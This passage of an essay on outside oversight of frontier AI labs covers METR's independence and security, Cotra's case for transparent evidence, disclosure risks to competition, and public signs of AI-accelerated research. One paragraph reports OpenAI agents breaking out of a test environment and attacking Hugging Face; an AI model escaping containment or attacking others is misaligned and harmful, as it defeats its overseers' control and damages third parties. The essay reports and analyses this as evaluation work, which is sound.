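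This also makes independence difficult. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Benton came from Anthropic. Frontier companies give METR access to models and free use of them for its research, and an evaluator that depends on companies for access could lose it by offending them. This doesn't show that METR's judgement is biased, and its criticism of Anthropic's February report suggests it isn't. Chan and colleagues suggest accredited private auditors or government bodies, whose access wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill.

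Secrets can also leak from evaluators, and one with detailed data from four frontier companies would be an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

In October, METR proposed a way to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of frontier AI. One of its researchers, writing for herself, had recently argued for a demanding version of this idea in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She objects that many company claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions. If evaluators release only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated thoroughly or went easy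 on the company.

METR came close to this standard in its investigation of OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she can. The assessment of Anthropic fell well short because of the company's redactions.

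### Would disclosure help rivals go faster?

Anthropic's main defence of those redactions is that the details would help other developers speed up. Cotra argues for more disclosure, but her reasoning partly supports Anthropic's. She argues that social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, and she wants them to learn more about safety this way. But if a document is detailed enough for a rival to learn how to monitor its agents, the rival could also learn from it how to get more research out of them.

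The argument is much stronger for methods than for rates of progress. A competitor could copy a training technique, but a quarterly figure for growth in training efficiency would show only that fast progress was possible. That might still encourage the competitor to spend more on automated research. But Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was speeding up its work, so a more exact number would probably add little.

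Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that a company could keep its lead through secrecy, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and other teams make the same discoveries.

Delaying disclosure would be a reasonable compromise for methods, since a six-month-old technique is worth less to a rival. It would be a poor compromise for the pace of progress, because if a company were improving its models three times as fast as before, a six-month delay would hide what used to be 18 months of progress.

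*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a treaty under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together and let each other see all their AI research. Roughly, everyone could see or run anything that one researcher could. Nobody could then gain a secret lead, and governments could agree to ban work that worried them. Without such an agreement, the same openness would give every developer the fastest methods and no reason to slow down, so a single company can't safely adopt the plan alone. This objection doesn't apply to publishing growth rates.

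### Signs visible from outside

Outsiders can estimate some measures without a company's permission. Chan and colleagues suggested in March that independent researchers start with how companies divide their computing power and how many researchers they employ. These estimates are rough, and headcount can keep rising until automation is nearly complete, but companies can't choose the baseline or when the estimates are published.

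Discoveries are a more direct sign. METR's *Notes* include an August 2026 study that used public records to check whether discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms were accelerating. Another study there followed the public contest to speed up NanoGPT's training, in which anyone can see whether a person or an agent made an improvement. Such records show how much AI adds to public research, but not how much it adds inside a company with better models and far more computing power.

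Public benchmarks also need to be checked against real work. In March, METR found that about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular software benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the programs' maintainers. Anyone who relied on the scores alone would have overestimated how useful the agents were.

All these signs depend on companies releasing their models or using them where others can see the results. Half of the interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. If that happens, public discoveries could continue at their usual pace while research inside the companies speeds up.
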